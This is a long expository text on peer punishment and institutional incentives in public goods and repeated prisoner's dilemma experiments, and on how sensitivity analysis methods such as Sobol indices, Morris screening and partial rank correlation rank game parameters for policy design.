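In the usual peer-punishment experiment, group members see what each of them contributed to the common fund and can then spend their own money to reduce another member's earnings. Someone who wants only money would never do this in the last round, since punishing costs money and there is no later round in which to recover it. By backward induction, nobody would punish in earlier rounds either, so the threat of punishment would not be credible.

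Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter showed in 2000 that many people punish others even when doing so costs them money, and that contributions rise as a result. Most punishment falls on those who contribute little. But both the punisher and the punished lose money, and in short experiments these losses can exceed the gain from higher contributions.

A higher ratio of fine to fee (what the target loses for each coin the punisher spends) makes free riding cheaper to punish, but it also increases the damage done by each coin spent in anger or on the wrong person. In the four-person game with an MPCR of 0.4, a player who withholds all 20 coins gains 12, because contributing them would return only eight. To cancel that gain, the other three players must remove 12 coins. This costs them four coins in total if each coin spent removes three, but 12 if each removes only one.

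The length of the game matters because groups may need to punish mainly at the start. Suppose the threat of punishment raises contributions in the same game by five coins per person, which leaves the group 12 coins better off each round. In each of the first five rounds, every member spends two coins on punishment, and each coin spent takes three from the person punished. Nobody punishes after that. The punishment destroys 160 coins in all, so the group breaks even in round 14. It loses 40 coins over ten rounds but gains 440 over 50. These numbers are invented, but Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton found the same pattern in 2008 when they compared games of 10 and 50 rounds. In the longer games, the gains from punishment exceeded its costs.

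An experimenter who runs only short games will underestimate how much punishment matters. A village that has shared a well for generations is more like a long game, although new arrivals may still have to learn that free riders are punished.

### Rewards, fines and who imposes them

*Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, 2011) combined 187 comparisons from 76 papers. It measured each effect as d, the difference in average cooperation between groups with and without the incentive, divided by the standard deviation. The average effect was 0.70 for punishment and 0.51 for reward, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

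They found no significant difference between incentives imposed by peers and those imposed by an authority, though they had expected punishment by peers to work better because people often suspect those in power of serving themselves. A water committee could therefore appoint a warden instead of relying on neighbours to confront one another, as long as the households accept the warden and can afford the wages.

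The data did support another of Balliet and colleagues' predictions, that incentives would raise cooperation more when they cost something to impose than when they were free. They argue that a person who pays to punish appears to care about the group, which makes others more willing to trust and cooperate. If they are right, peer punishment works partly because of the expense that also makes it inefficient. But this comparison is between different experiments, and those with free incentives may have differed in other ways, for instance by having the experimenter impose the fines.

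Punishment was also more effective when groups stayed together than when members changed after every round or played only once. In a stable group, if someone who has been fined then cooperates more, both they and the people who fined them can benefit in later rounds.

Balliet and colleagues, like Dawes, note that an incentive can increase cooperation and still be an inefficient solution. They add that incentives can backfire when people retaliate, lose trust in others, or begin to treat an ethical question as a matter of price. The average effects include any such damage that occurred during the experiments, but not what happens after an institution withdraws its fines.

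### Combining six decades of experiments

No single experiment covers all of these features. Jin, Spadaro and Balliet (2024), in *Institutions and Cooperation*, compared nine of them using the Cooperation Databank, a machine-readable collection of social dilemma experiments. They first compared average cooperation across studies, using 2,340 cooperation rates from 229,528 participants. They then combined the results of experiments that varied one feature and kept the rest of the design the same.

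The second method gives better evidence of cause and effect. The table shows its results, taken from the supplement to *Institutions and Cooperation*. It states each change either in the direction that Jin and colleagues compared or in the direction that should favour cooperation. The prediction interval is the range in which the true effect in a new study would fall 95% of the time.

| Change | Effect (d) | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval | Studies |
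|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add punishment | 0.60 | 0.49 to 0.71 | −0.64 to 1.84 | 91 |
| Reduce the conflict of interest | 0.49 | 0.35 to 0.63 | −0.39 to 1.37 | 43 |
| Allow communication | 0.46 | 0.34 to 0.59 | −0.69 to 1.62 | 76 |
| Add rewards | 0.46 | 0.19 to 0.73 | −0.88 to 1.79 | 20 |
| Keep the same partners | 0.46 | 0.11 to 0.81 | −0.62 to 1.54 | 10 |
| Make the group smaller | 0.35 | 0.21 to 0.49 | −0.66 to 1.36 | 60 |
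| Give players equal positions | 0.01 | −0.06 to 0.09 | −0.48 to 0.51 | 39 |
| Have players choose simultaneously | −0.11 | −0.31 to 0.10 | −1.30 to 1.09 | 33 |

Punishment ranks first, but its confidence interval overlaps with those of the next four factors. The effects of rewards, stable partners and a lower conflict of interest may be somewhat inflated, because tests showed signs of publication bias for all three.

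The prediction interval for punishment is so wide that, if effects follow a bell curve, about one new study in six would have a true effect below zero. The effects of the top six features vary more between settings than their averages differ from each other. Some of that variation comes from differences between societies and some from the other parameters of the game, which is why Alsobay and colleagues varied 14 of them together.

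Two of these interactions appear in the combined data. Punishment had a larger effect in repeated games than in one-shot games. Communication helped more when the K-index was low, meaning players had less to gain from mutual cooperation relative to the range of payoffs. This need not conflict with Vespa and colleagues' finding that communication had little effect at δ = 0.5, because the K-index describes a single round, while their result concerns whether future rounds matter enough to make cooperation an equilibrium.

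### Rankings from comparisons across studies

Jin and colleagues' other method, the comparison across studies, gives a different impression of some features. It uses a regression to predict each experiment's cooperation rate from several of its features together. For a game with the payoffs of the example matrix (a K-index of 0.42) in which half the players would otherwise cooperate, the coefficients imply that allowing communication would raise cooperation by about 14 percentage points. Sanctions would add about 13 points among fixed partners and eight among strangers. Raising R from 500 to 600, which increases the K-index to 0.56, would add three.

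Two-way discussion was associated with more cooperation than one-way messages, which did no better than no communication. Few studies used one-way messages, so the estimate is imprecise, but the result is still a reason for the water committee to hold a meeting instead of sending out a notice.

In this regression, neither group size nor stable partners had a clear association with cooperation, although both had an effect in the experiments that varied them directly. For group size, the reason may be that the estimate depends on which other parameters are held constant, a problem that Isaac, Walker and Williams tried to solve. The regression holds the K-index constant, so in the public goods game the MPCR has to fall as the group grows. The four-person game has an MPCR of 0.4 and a K-index of 0.33, and a group of eight has the same K-index only if the MPCR drops to 0.22. When Jin and colleagues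 controlled for the MPCR instead, in 1,110 linear public goods games, larger groups cooperated slightly more, though this too fell just short of significance.

Jin and colleagues also ranked features by how well they predict cooperation. When they added each feature separately to a model with only background variables, communication accounted for 3.6% of the variation in cooperation rates, sanctions for 3.4% and the K-index for 1.8%. They then used a random forest, a machine-learning method that can detect curved relationships and interactions between variables. The supplement to *Institutions and Cooperation* lists the forest's most important predictors in this order: year of the study, conflict of interest, participants' average age, group size, communication and sanctions.

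The two rankings use the same data but almost reverse the order of the features a designer can change. Communication and sanctions rank first by explained variation, but below conflict of interest and group size in the random forest. Year helps predict cooperation because cooperation rates have risen slightly over the decades, but a designer can't change it. All the variables in the main regression together explain only 12.5% of the variation.

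Comparing cooperation rates across studies can be misleading. For example, experiments that used deception had higher cooperation rates. But many of them used fake partners whose choices the experimenter had fixed in advance, and a partner programmed to cooperate may encourage cooperation in return. When Jin and colleagues kept only experiments with real partners, the association with deception was smaller and no longer significant. Researchers who study communication or sanctions may also choose different games and payoffs from other researchers, and a regression can correct only for differences that the databank records.

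Both methods measure cooperation rather than earnings, so a sanction that lowers total earnings can still rank near the top. Jin and colleagues also left out 188 records in which the participants were not strangers from the comparison across studies. Households on the same water system usually know each other, and may already talk and punish one another without any rule requiring it.

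## How sensitivity analysis ranks parameters

Jin and colleagues got two different rankings of the parameters from the same experiments, using two models and two definitions of importance. Both definitions come from sensitivity analysis, which measures how much a model's output, such as the predicted cooperation rate, depends on each of its inputs, such as payoffs, group size and game length.

*The future of sensitivity analysis* distinguishes data-driven models, which map inputs directly to outputs, from mechanistic models, which simulate the process in between. Jin and colleagues' random forest is data-driven, while Embrey and colleagues' simulation of players who learn from one supergame to the next is mechanistic. With both kinds, sensitivity analysis ranks parameters by their effect on the model's output, so the ranking applies to real groups only if the model predicts their behavior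 well.

### The procedure

An analyst goes through five steps.

1. Choose the outcome. First-round cooperation, average cooperation and efficiency may each give a different ranking.
2. Choose the inputs, and give each one a range and a distribution, for example groups of 2 to 20 with every size equally likely.
3. Sample combinations of input values.
4. Run the model on each combination, several times if it has a random element.
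5. Calculate each input's contribution, and check whether the ranking survives a larger or a fresh sample.

Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019) point out in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* that the result can't cover anything the analyst holds fixed. If every simulated player is selfish, for instance, the ranking may not hold for players who care about others.

When a model is slow, analysts often replace it with an emulator, a fast statistical approximation fitted to a limited number of runs. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (Francom and Nachtsheim, 2025) tests this on a model of material strength with ten inputs. An emulator fitted to 1,000 runs gave nearly the same results as two million runs of the model itself. A statistical model of cooperation is similar, but it is fitted to the behavior of groups of people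 instead of runs of a slow model. For one common type of emulator, Francom and Nachtsheim suggest 10 to 100 runs per input, which would mean 140 to 1,400 runs for the 14 parameters that Alsobay and colleagues varied. Groups playing under identical rules also differ from one another, so a model of people probably needs more data than that.

### Changing one input at a time

The simplest method starts from a baseline, changes one input, records the effect, and restores the input before changing the next. To see what can go wrong, suppose a model predicts how many percentage points an institution adds to cooperation:

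output = 10C + 20CL

C is 1 if the group can communicate and 0 if it can't. L is 1 if the game is long and 0 if it is short. The term 20CL is an interaction effect, because a long game helps only groups that can communicate.

| | Short game (L = 0) | Long game (L = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No communication (C = 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Communication (C = 1) | 10 | 30 |

From a baseline of no communication and a short game, one-at-a-time variation gives an effect of 10 for C and 0 for L. The effect of L is 0 from any baseline where C = 0. If both inputs start at 1, the effects are 30 for C and 20 for L. An analyst who started from a village that never holds meetings would wrongly conclude that longer permits never help.

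Varying one input at a time leaves out more of the possible combinations as the number of inputs grows. Saltelli and Annoni (2010) gave a geometric proof of this in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*. If three inputs each run from 0 to 1, their combinations fill a cube. Moving one input at a time from the centre never leads outside the sphere that touches the cube's faces, and that sphere fills about half the cube. The equivalent figure is 0.25% with ten inputs and about 0.004% with 14. The proof doesn't show whether anything important happens in the unexplored region, and in a model without interactions between inputs, nothing does.

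Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields. They found that 34% varied inputs one at a time, a method suited to linear models, though fewer than one in ten used a model that was clearly linear.

Varying one parameter at a time is still useful because a plot of cooperation against δ, with the other parameters fixed, can reveal a threshold that an average over thousands of parameter combinations would hide.

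### Sampling combinations

Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together. Trying every combination is usually impractical, since 14 inputs with three values each give 4.8 million combinations. Random draws need far fewer runs, but a small random sample can leave parts of an input's range almost empty.

Latin hypercube sampling covers each input's range evenly, but it doesn't guarantee even coverage of the combinations of values. For N runs, the analyst divides each input's distribution into N equally likely intervals and draws one value from each. The analyst then combines the inputs' values at random, using each value once. In a sample of 100 games with δ distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, exactly one game has a δ between 0.50 and 0.51. In *A methodology for performing global uncertainty and sensitivity analysis in systems biology*, Marino, Hogue and colleagues (2008) say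 that N must exceed the number of inputs and should usually be much larger.

Sobol sampling uses a fixed sequence of points in which each new point tends to fall in a gap left by the earlier ones. It covers combinations of parameter values more evenly than a Latin hypercube does, and the analyst can extend the sequence if the first results are too imprecise. With a Latin hypercube, the analyst has to choose the number of points, N, in advance. Despite their name, Sobol indices, which measure importance, don't require Sobol sampling.

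### Shares of the variance

Suppose that independent flips of a fair coin set C and L. The four outputs in the table are then equally likely, with a mean of 10 and a variance of 150. Sobol indices divide this variance between the inputs. The first-order index of an input x_i is

S_i = Var(E[y | x_i]) / Var(y).

Here E[y | x_i] is the average output for a given value of x_i. The average is 0 without communication and 20 with it. The variance of those two averages is 100, so C has a first-order index of 100/150, or 0.67. The averages for short and long games are 5 and 15, with a variance of 25, so the index for L is 0.17. The remaining 0.17 comes from the interaction between C and L.

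The total index adds every interaction in which the input takes part:

S_Ti = E[Var(y | all inputs except x_i)] / Var(y).

The total index of x_i is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if one knew every input except x_i. It is 0.83 for C and 0.33 for L. The two values add up to more than 1 because each includes the interaction between C and L. An input whose total index exceeds its first-order index must be part of an interaction, so comparing the two indices is a useful check on one-at-a-time results.

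To estimate the total index of L, a computer can run the model in pairs, changing only L to a newly drawn value for the second run of each pair. Half the average squared difference between the paired results is the variance that L accounts for. In the example, this is 50 out of a total variance of 150, so the total index of L is one third.

Variance shares have no sign, so an input that reduces cooperation can rank as high as one that increases it. They also depend on the scale of the output. Francom and Nachtsheim note that taking the logarithm of the output can change them substantially, so analyzing cooperation rates may give different results from analyzing their log-odds.

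### Cheaper screening

If the model is too slow for this, Morris screening can at least find the inputs that deserve more attention. It repeats one-at-a-time changes from many random starting points. Each change gives an elementary effect,

d_i = [y(x_1, …, x_i + Δ, …, x_p) − y(x)] / Δ,

where Δ is the size of the step. The analyst then looks at the mean and the spread of the effects for each input, usually averaging their absolute values so that positive and negative effects don't cancel out.

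In the example, the effect of C is 10 or 30 and the effect of L is 0 or 20. The means are 20 and 10, and both inputs have a standard deviation of 10. These standard deviations show that each input's effect varies, but not whether an interaction or a curved relationship causes the variation. Francom and Nachtsheim needed only 44 runs of the material-strength model to identify the same three leading inputs as the variance-based methods.

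### Partial rank correlation

Partial rank correlation is also cheap, and Nay and Vorobeychik used it to rank the parameters of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The analyst replaces every value of the inputs and the output with its rank, from smallest to largest. One regression then predicts the rank of x_i from the ranks of the other inputs, and another predicts the rank of y from the same inputs. The partial rank correlation is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained:

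PRCC_i = corr(rank(x_i) − predicted rank(x_i), rank(y) − predicted rank(y)).

The partial rank correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and measures how consistently the output rises or falls with an input once the other inputs are accounted for. It doesn't measure how much the output changes.

In the example, the partial rank correlations are 0.97 for C and 0.71 for L. Suppose a long game adds only two points, instead of 20, for groups that can communicate. The four outputs become 0, 0, 10 and 12. Their order is unchanged, so the partial rank correlations stay the same. But L's total share of the variance falls from 0.33 to less than 0.02, so a designer who read 0.71 as a large effect would be wrong in this case.

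*Modeling the burden of long COVID in California with quality adjusted life-years* makes this mistake. It correctly defines the measure as a measure of monotonicity, but then treats values near 1 or −1 as signs of a greater effect on the outcome.

Partial rank correlation can also miss a large effect that changes direction. In a predator-prey model, Marino and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.06 between the predators' death rate and their number on day nine, yet a variance-based method ranked the death rate first. If cooperation rises with group size up to 15 and then falls, as Capraro and Barcelo suggested, group size could also appear unimportant. Marino and colleagues also warn that tied ranks make the correlations unreliable for inputs with few possible values. Many features of institutions, such as whether people can communicate, have only two possible values.

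### Permutation importance and SHAP values

Permutation importance is the shuffling method by which Alsobay and colleagues ranked communication first:

importance of x_i = error after shuffling x_i − error before.

If a model has learned the example formula perfectly, shuffling C raises the mean squared error from 0 to 250 and shuffling L raises it to 100. Each increase is twice the variance counted in that input's total index, which is always true for a perfect model with independent inputs.

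SHAP values, which Alsobay and colleagues also used, explain one prediction at a time. Each input gets a share of the difference between that prediction and the average prediction. For example, a model might predict 30 for a long game with communication when its average prediction is 10. Learning first that the game has communication (C) raises the expected prediction from 10 to 20, and then learning that the game is long (L) raises it to 30. In the opposite order, L raises it from 10 to 15 and C raises it from 15 to 30. Averaging each input's contribution over the two orders gives C a SHAP value of 12.5 and L a value of 7.5. With more inputs, the average covers every possible order.

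An input's SHAP value can differ from the effect of changing that input. In a long game without communication, game length (L) has a SHAP value of 2.5 because long games do better than short ones on average, but shortening that game would make no difference.

Shapley effects apply the same averaging to the variance. They give 0.75 to C and 0.25 to L, splitting the interaction equally.

| Measure | C | L |
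|---|---|---|
| One at a time, from C = 0 and L = 0 | 10 | 0 |
| One at a time, from C = 1 and L = 1 | 30 | 20 |
| Morris screening, mean effect | 20 | 10 |
| Partial rank correlation | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| First-order index | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Total index | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Shapley effect | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Permutation importance | 250 | 100 |
| SHAP, average absolute value | 10 | 5 |

Every measure ranks C first, but C is four times as important as L by the first-order index and twice as important by Morris screening. In models with more inputs, such differences can change the ranking. In the material-strength model, Francom and Nachtsheim found that one input ranked second by its share of the variance but third by a measure based on the whole output distribution.

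### Ranges and distributions

The ranking in the example depends on the coin flips being fair. If nine groups in ten can communicate and the formula stays the same, C varies little and L matters in nearly every group. The first-order index of C then falls from 0.67 to 0.29, while that of L rises from 0.17 to 0.64. The ranking by total index also reverses, with 0.36 for C and 0.71 for L.

A parameter's range also affects its rank. If the output rises in a straight line with an input, doubling the input's range quadruples the variance it contributes. An analyst who gives an uncertain parameter a generous range to be safe will therefore push it up the ranking.

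Even when the ends of a parameter's range are fixed, its rank can depend on the scale used for sampling. A δ from 0.5 to 0.95 is the same as an expected length of 2 to 20 rounds. If all values of δ are equally likely, half the games have an expected length below 3.6 rounds, but if all expected lengths are equally likely, half are above 11. Marino and colleagues varied eight inputs in a model of HIV infection. When they sampled on a logarithmic scale instead of a linear one, only one of the top three inputs by partial rank correlation stayed in the top three.

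### Correlated inputs

Sobol indices divide the variance into separate shares only if the inputs are independent, and in data pooled from many laboratories they seldom are. Suppose experimenters who allow communication also tend to run long games, so that C and L match in 80% of games. The first-order indices become 0.84 and 0.60, which add up to far more than 1, and the total indices fall to 0.40 and 0.16. Because the total indices are smaller than the first-order ones, comparing them no longer reveals the interaction.

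Shapley effects still add up to 1, at 0.62 for C and 0.38 for L, and Francom and Nachtsheim recommend them for correlated inputs. But *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) warns that they can't separate interaction from dependence. If the output were 10C, so that game length had no effect, L would still get a Shapley effect of 0.18 with the same correlation, because a game's length helps predict whether the players could communicate.

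Permutation importance has a different problem, because shuffling can create games that nobody would run. In a public goods game with 20 players, a marginal per capita return (MPCR) of 0.1 doubles every contribution. If shuffling moves that value to a group of four, the group gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin contributed, so the game is no longer a social dilemma. The model has to extrapolate to predict what people would do in such games, and its errors affect the ranking.

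### Errors in the model

A ranking can be stable and still wrong about people. Suppose an analyst has data that follow the example formula, again with independent inputs, but fits a regression without an interaction term. The best fit is 20C + 10L − 5, which explains 83% of the variance, far more than Jin and colleagues' main regression explained. But it implies that a long game adds 10 points whether or not people can communicate, when the true effect is 20 points if they can and 0 if they can't. No sensitivity analysis of that regression could reveal the interaction, because the regression doesn't contain one.

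Random variation in a simulation can also distort the results. Marino and colleagues suggest adding a dummy input that the model never uses, and ignoring any real input that scores no higher. In a tuberculosis simulation with a random element, the dummy's total index was 24%. Averaging four runs for each combination of inputs cut that by more than half. They increase the sample size until two successive analyses agree on the most important inputs. For data-driven models, analysts can also refit the model to resampled data and see how often the order changes.

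These checks don't test the choice of model. Saltelli and colleagues point out that different teams can build completely different models from the same data, so comparing rankings across several plausible models is also useful.

### From an important input to a useful policy

Sensitivity analysis is commonly used for factor prioritization, which the online guide *Sensitivity Analysis* describes as looking for the uncertain inputs that contribute most to the variability of the output. An analyst can then measure those inputs more precisely. But a policy designer may be unable to change a high-ranking input, such as the year of the study in Jin and colleagues' random forest.

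An input can also rank high without affecting the outcome, as L did when it was only correlated with communication. If experimenters assign the parameters at random, an accurate model's predictions reflect cause and effect in the games they ran. When the data come from separate studies, other differences between the studies may explain an input's apparent effect.

These measures also leave out costs and the rules already in force. If households in a village already meet every month, C, the highest-ranked input in the example, is already 1 and can't add anything more, but longer permits would add 20 points. In a village with short permits and no meetings, longer permits alone would add nothing, meetings alone would add 10 points, and both together would add 30.

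## Rankings from models fitted to repeated prisoner's dilemmas

A model fitted to many experiments can predict cooperation in games that nobody has played, and an analyst can use it to rank the parameters. Nay and Vorobeychik did this for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They combined 168,386 decisions from eight earlier papers, covering 30 game structures, each with its own combination of payoffs, length and other rules.

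### Two regressions

The model describes each game by seven variables. Two are payoff indices: the K-index, (R − P)/(T − S), and r2, (R − S)/(T − S). Two more are δ and the probability of an error in carrying out a choice. The other three indicate whether the game has a random ending, whether its payoffs depend partly on chance ("payoff risk"), and whether it is played in continuous time. For games with a known last round, Nay and Vorobeychik calculated δ from the number of rounds, so a ten-round game has a δ of 0.9.

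A logistic regression predicts a player's first move. It turns a weighted sum of the variables into a probability of cooperating:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−weighted sum)).

The sum includes interactions between δ and each payoff index, so the effect of the payoffs can depend on the length of the game. A separate regression predicts all later moves from the same variables plus both players' previous moves and the round number. It also allows for players responding less to each other's moves when errors are common.

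To predict a whole game, a computer draws both players' first moves from the first-move regression, feeds them into the later-move regression to draw the second-round moves, and repeats the second step for each later round. The only input needed is the rules of the game.

### Tests on new games

Nay and Vorobeychik left out one structure at a time, fitted the model to the other 29 and used it to predict play in the omitted one. Given the players' real previous moves, the model correctly predicted 68% of first moves and 86% of later ones.

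The 86% is less impressive than it seems, because people tend to repeat their moves. *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models* (Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder, 2024) reports that, in a partly overlapping set of experiments, guessing that each person will repeat their previous move is right 84.6% of the time.

Predicting cooperation from the rules alone is harder but more useful to a designer. The table shows how well several models did this. The typical error is the root mean squared error, in percentage points.

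| Model | Average cooperation: correlation | Average cooperation: typical error | Cooperation by round: correlation | Cooperation by round: typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both regressions | 0.77 | 13 | 0.76 | 15 |
| First-move regression only | 0.82 | 11 | 0.71 | 15 |
| Later-move regression only | 0.72 | 14 | 0.71 | 16 |
| An earlier learning model | 0.11 | 19 | 0.24 | 21 |

Guessing that a game's average cooperation will equal the average of the other games gives a typical error of 20 points. Using both regressions together reduces that error by a little over a third. The first-move regression alone does slightly better, though the difference is not statistically significant. Small errors in the simulated early rounds may carry over into later ones. The full model follows cooperation from round to round slightly better, but this difference isn't significant either.

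These tests are easier than predicting a new experiment. For 28 of the 30 structures, the training data still included other games from the same paper, with similar participants and instructions. A stricter test would leave out a whole paper at a time.

### The ranking

Nay and Vorobeychik then refitted the model to all 30 structures, drew thousands of hypothetical games by Latin hypercube sampling and simulated play in each. They ranked the parameters by partial rank correlation, which measures how consistently cooperation rises or falls as a parameter increases, not how large the change is.

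The parameters fell into three pairs, and the analysis could not separate the two members of any pair. δ and r2 had the strongest positive association with cooperation, followed by a random ending and the K-index. Errors and payoff risk lowered cooperation.

Nay and Vorobeychik were surprised that r2 ranked above the K-index, the usual measure of how much a game's payoffs favour cooperation. They concluded that raising the benefit of mutual cooperation relative to being the only cooperator matters more than raising it relative to mutual defection. This answers the question they asked about shared water systems.

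### First moves and game structure

The best predictor of a later move was the player's own previous move. To see how much the start of a game matters, Nay and Vorobeychik made the simulated players all cooperate or all defect in the first round. They did this under average rules, or under the rules that their ranking suggested would most help or most hinder cooperation.

| First round | Rules of the game | Cooperation in later rounds |
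|---|---|---|
| All defect | Average | 0.18 |
| All defect | Most favourable | 0.43 |
| All cooperate | Least favourable | 0.35 |
| All cooperate | Average | 0.68 |

Under average rules, changing the first move changes later cooperation by 50 points. Good rules make up for half the damage from a bad start, and bad rules remove about two thirds of the benefit of a good start.

Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder found similar persistence in real play. People cooperated 97% of the time after a round of mutual cooperation, 5% after mutual defection and about a third of the time when only one player had cooperated. The first round's outcome alone explained 58% of the variation in cooperation in the rest of a supergame. The payoffs and δ alone explained 19%, and adding them to the first-round outcome raised the share only to 59%.

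The rules seem to work mainly by influencing whether people cooperate at the start. In games where δ was well above the risk-dominance threshold, 70% cooperated in the first round, compared with 32% in the other games. But after mutual cooperation, cooperation rates were almost the same, at 97% and 95%.

People who choose to cooperate at first are probably more cooperative than average, which would partly explain why they keep cooperating. Neighbours also know that they can't learn anything about a household from a first move that a rule required. We therefore can't safely conclude that people would keep working if a water committee compelled everyone to work in the first season and then lifted the requirement.

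### What a higher r2 means

Readers could easily mistake the advice to raise r2 for advice to protect lone cooperators. Nay and Vorobeychik don't make the following calculations, but these use only the definitions of the indices and the paper's data.

The payoff range, T − S, has three parts: the temptation to exploit a cooperator (T − R), the gain from mutual cooperation (R − P) and the loss from cooperating alone (P − S). In the example matrix these make up about 42%, 42% and 15% of the range. The K-index is the share that comes from mutual cooperation, while r2 also includes the share that comes from cooperating alone.

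The K-index rises from 0.42 to 0.46 whether a designer cuts T by 60 or raises S by 60. But cutting T raises r2 from 0.58 to 0.63, while raising S lowers it to 0.54, so a committee that raised S by compensating households for working alone would reduce r2. SizeBAD ranks raising S well above cutting T in this matrix.

A partial rank correlation controls for the other inputs, so the result for r2 describes what happens when r2 rises and the K-index stays the same. The temptation share must then shrink, and the lone cooperator's loss must grow by the same amount. On this reading, the high rank of r2 means that temptation discourages cooperation more than risk does.

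### What thirty games can show

The 168,386 decisions provide less evidence about the effects of the rules than their number suggests. Everyone in a given structure faced the same payoffs and δ, so more decisions in that structure show more precisely how people play that game, but not how they would play under other rules. The first-move regression has to estimate nine effects of the rules from 30 structures, many of which differ in only one or two respects.

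In most of the experiments, r2 and the K-index rise together, and only two of the eight papers come close to separating them. Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment varied only R, so both indices rose by the same amount. In Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber's experiment on errors, r2 always rose by half as much as the K-index.

One of these is by Daniel Friedman and Ryan Oprea, whose games lasted eight short periods. With payoffs rescaled so that S is 0 and R is 10, T was 18 or 14 and P was 8 or 4. The table gives the cooperation rates.

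| | T = 18 | T = 14 |
|---|---|---|
| P = 8 | 27% | 33% |
| P = 4 | 54% | 62% |

Lowering P raises the K-index but leaves r2 unchanged, and it increased cooperation by 27 points at the higher T and 29 points at the lower T. Lowering T by the same amount raises r2 from 0.56 to 0.71 and slightly raises the K-index, but it increased cooperation by only 6 points at the higher P and 8 points at the lower P. Here the K-index clearly mattered more than r2, contrary to the ranking.

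The other is Dal Bó's 2005 experiment, which kept the K-index at one third and varied r2, δ and the type of ending. Random endings raised cooperation by 11 to 18 points, and raising δ from 0.5 to 0.75 raised it by 5 to 12 points. Raising r2 from 0.61 to 0.72 raised cooperation by one point in each of three comparisons and by eight points in the fourth, where the change also made cooperation an equilibrium. The change in r2 covered only about a quarter of its range in the data, so a larger one might matter more, but these results give little reason to rank r2 as high as δ.

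The high rank of r2 may instead come from comparing different papers. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment at δ = 0.75, cooperation rose by 56 points as the K-index went from 0.18 to 0.61. In the games where one choice in eight was reversed, it rose by 23 points as the K-index went from 0.20 to 0.60. Since r2 rose twice as much in Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment, a regression could attribute the difference in cooperation to r2. But errors could also weaken the effect of payoffs, and the model includes no interaction between errors and payoffs.

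All five structures with a positive error rate come from that one paper. In its most favourable game, cooperation was 74% without errors, 78% when one choice in 16 was reversed and 57% when one in eight was. The evidence on payoff risk comes from two comparisons, which agree well. When chance affected the payoffs, cooperation fell from 60% to 35% in an experiment by Yoella Bereby-Meyer and Alvin Roth, and from 57% to 31% in one by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues.

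The simulated games also extend far beyond the real ones.

| Parameter | Range in the 30 structures | Range in the simulated games |
|---|---|---|
| K-index | 0.11 to 0.61 | 0 to 1 |
| r2 | 0.53 to 0.95 | 0 to 1 |
| δ | 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.45 to 0.95 |
| Error | 0 to 0.125 | 0 to 0.50 |

Nay and Vorobeychik required r2 to exceed the K-index. If they discarded the draws that broke this rule, r2 was below 0.5 in a quarter of the simulated games. In those games 2R is less than T + S, which violates a condition in their own definition of the repeated game. At the highest error rate, every move would in effect be a coin flip, so players would cooperate half the time whatever the payoffs.

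Only about 8% of the simulated games fall within the tested range for all four parameters. The ranking therefore depends mostly on how the regressions extrapolate. The confidence intervals don't seem to reflect this, because they appear to come from resampling the simulated games. If so, simulating more games would make the intervals narrower without adding any evidence about people. Repeating the analysis within the tested ranges would be a simple improvement, though it would still rely on only 30 structures.

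Nay and Vorobeychik also pooled all the supergames without recording how many each person had already played, although δ affects experienced players far more than beginners. Their ranking therefore averages over whatever amounts of practice the original experimenters gave people.

### A model of learning

Learning is central to Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's model. They used 232,298 choices by 2,612 people in 161 laboratory sessions, all with random endings and no errors.

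In their model, the rules and past experience affect only the first move of each supergame. The probability of cooperating in that move is

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(α + β × margin + e))).

The margin is δ minus the risk-dominance threshold. The experience term e starts at zero. After each supergame, it rises by λ times the player's total earnings if the player opened with cooperation and falls by that amount if the player opened with defection, so people become more likely to repeat an opening that earned a lot. Earnings are scaled so that a round of mutual defection is worth 0 and a round of mutual cooperation is worth 1.

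In later rounds, the simulated players cooperate with fixed probabilities that depend only on the previous round: 0.995 after mutual cooperation, 0.355 after only one player cooperated and 0.012 after mutual defection. The model's other three parameters determine the first move and are estimated at α = −0.268, β = 1.291 and λ = 0.182.

For the example matrix at δ = 0.75, the margin is 0.17, and the formula gives a 49% chance that a beginner will cooperate. The next table shows how one four-round supergame would change that chance.

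| First supergame | Chance of opening with cooperation in the next |
|---|---|
| Both cooperate throughout | 66% |
| The player cooperates and the partner defects, then both defect | 47% |
| The player defects and the partner cooperates, then both defect | 40% |
| Both defect throughout | 49% |

A successful partnership has by far the largest effect. A player who successfully exploits a partner learns more from it than the victim does, because T is much further above P than S is below it.

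Experience soon outweighs the direct effect of the rules. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder estimate that by the last supergame, experience accounts for about 88% of the variation between treatments in predicted first-round cooperation. The payoffs still matter because they determine which first moves people find rewarding. This may be why the effect of δ grows with practice. A larger δ allows more rounds of mutual cooperation, which strongly reinforces cooperating in the first round.

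Either cutting T by 60 or raising S by 60 in the example matrix increases the margin from 0.17 to 0.21, so the two changes have the same direct effect in the model. A rough calculation from the published estimates suggests that their effects on learning are almost equal too. The learning model therefore ranks the two changes about equally, whereas r2 ranks cutting T higher and SizeBAD ranks raising S higher. In some other games the learning model distinguishes between temptation and risk, but Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder note that too few experiments have varied g and ℓ while keeping the margin constant to test this directly.

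### Comparison with machine learning

Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder compared their model with several machine-learning methods on three tasks. The tasks were to predict average cooperation in new sessions, in sessions from a range of margins missing from the training data, and in the second halves of sessions after training only on first halves. The predictions used the actual lengths of the supergames but no data on how people in those sessions played. The table gives typical errors in percentage points.

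| Method | New sessions | New range of margins | Second halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for every session | 23 | 30 | 26 |
| Regression on the margin alone | 14 | 16 | 17 |
| Best machine-learning method | 12 | 15 | 16 |
| Learning model | 12 | 13 | 15 |

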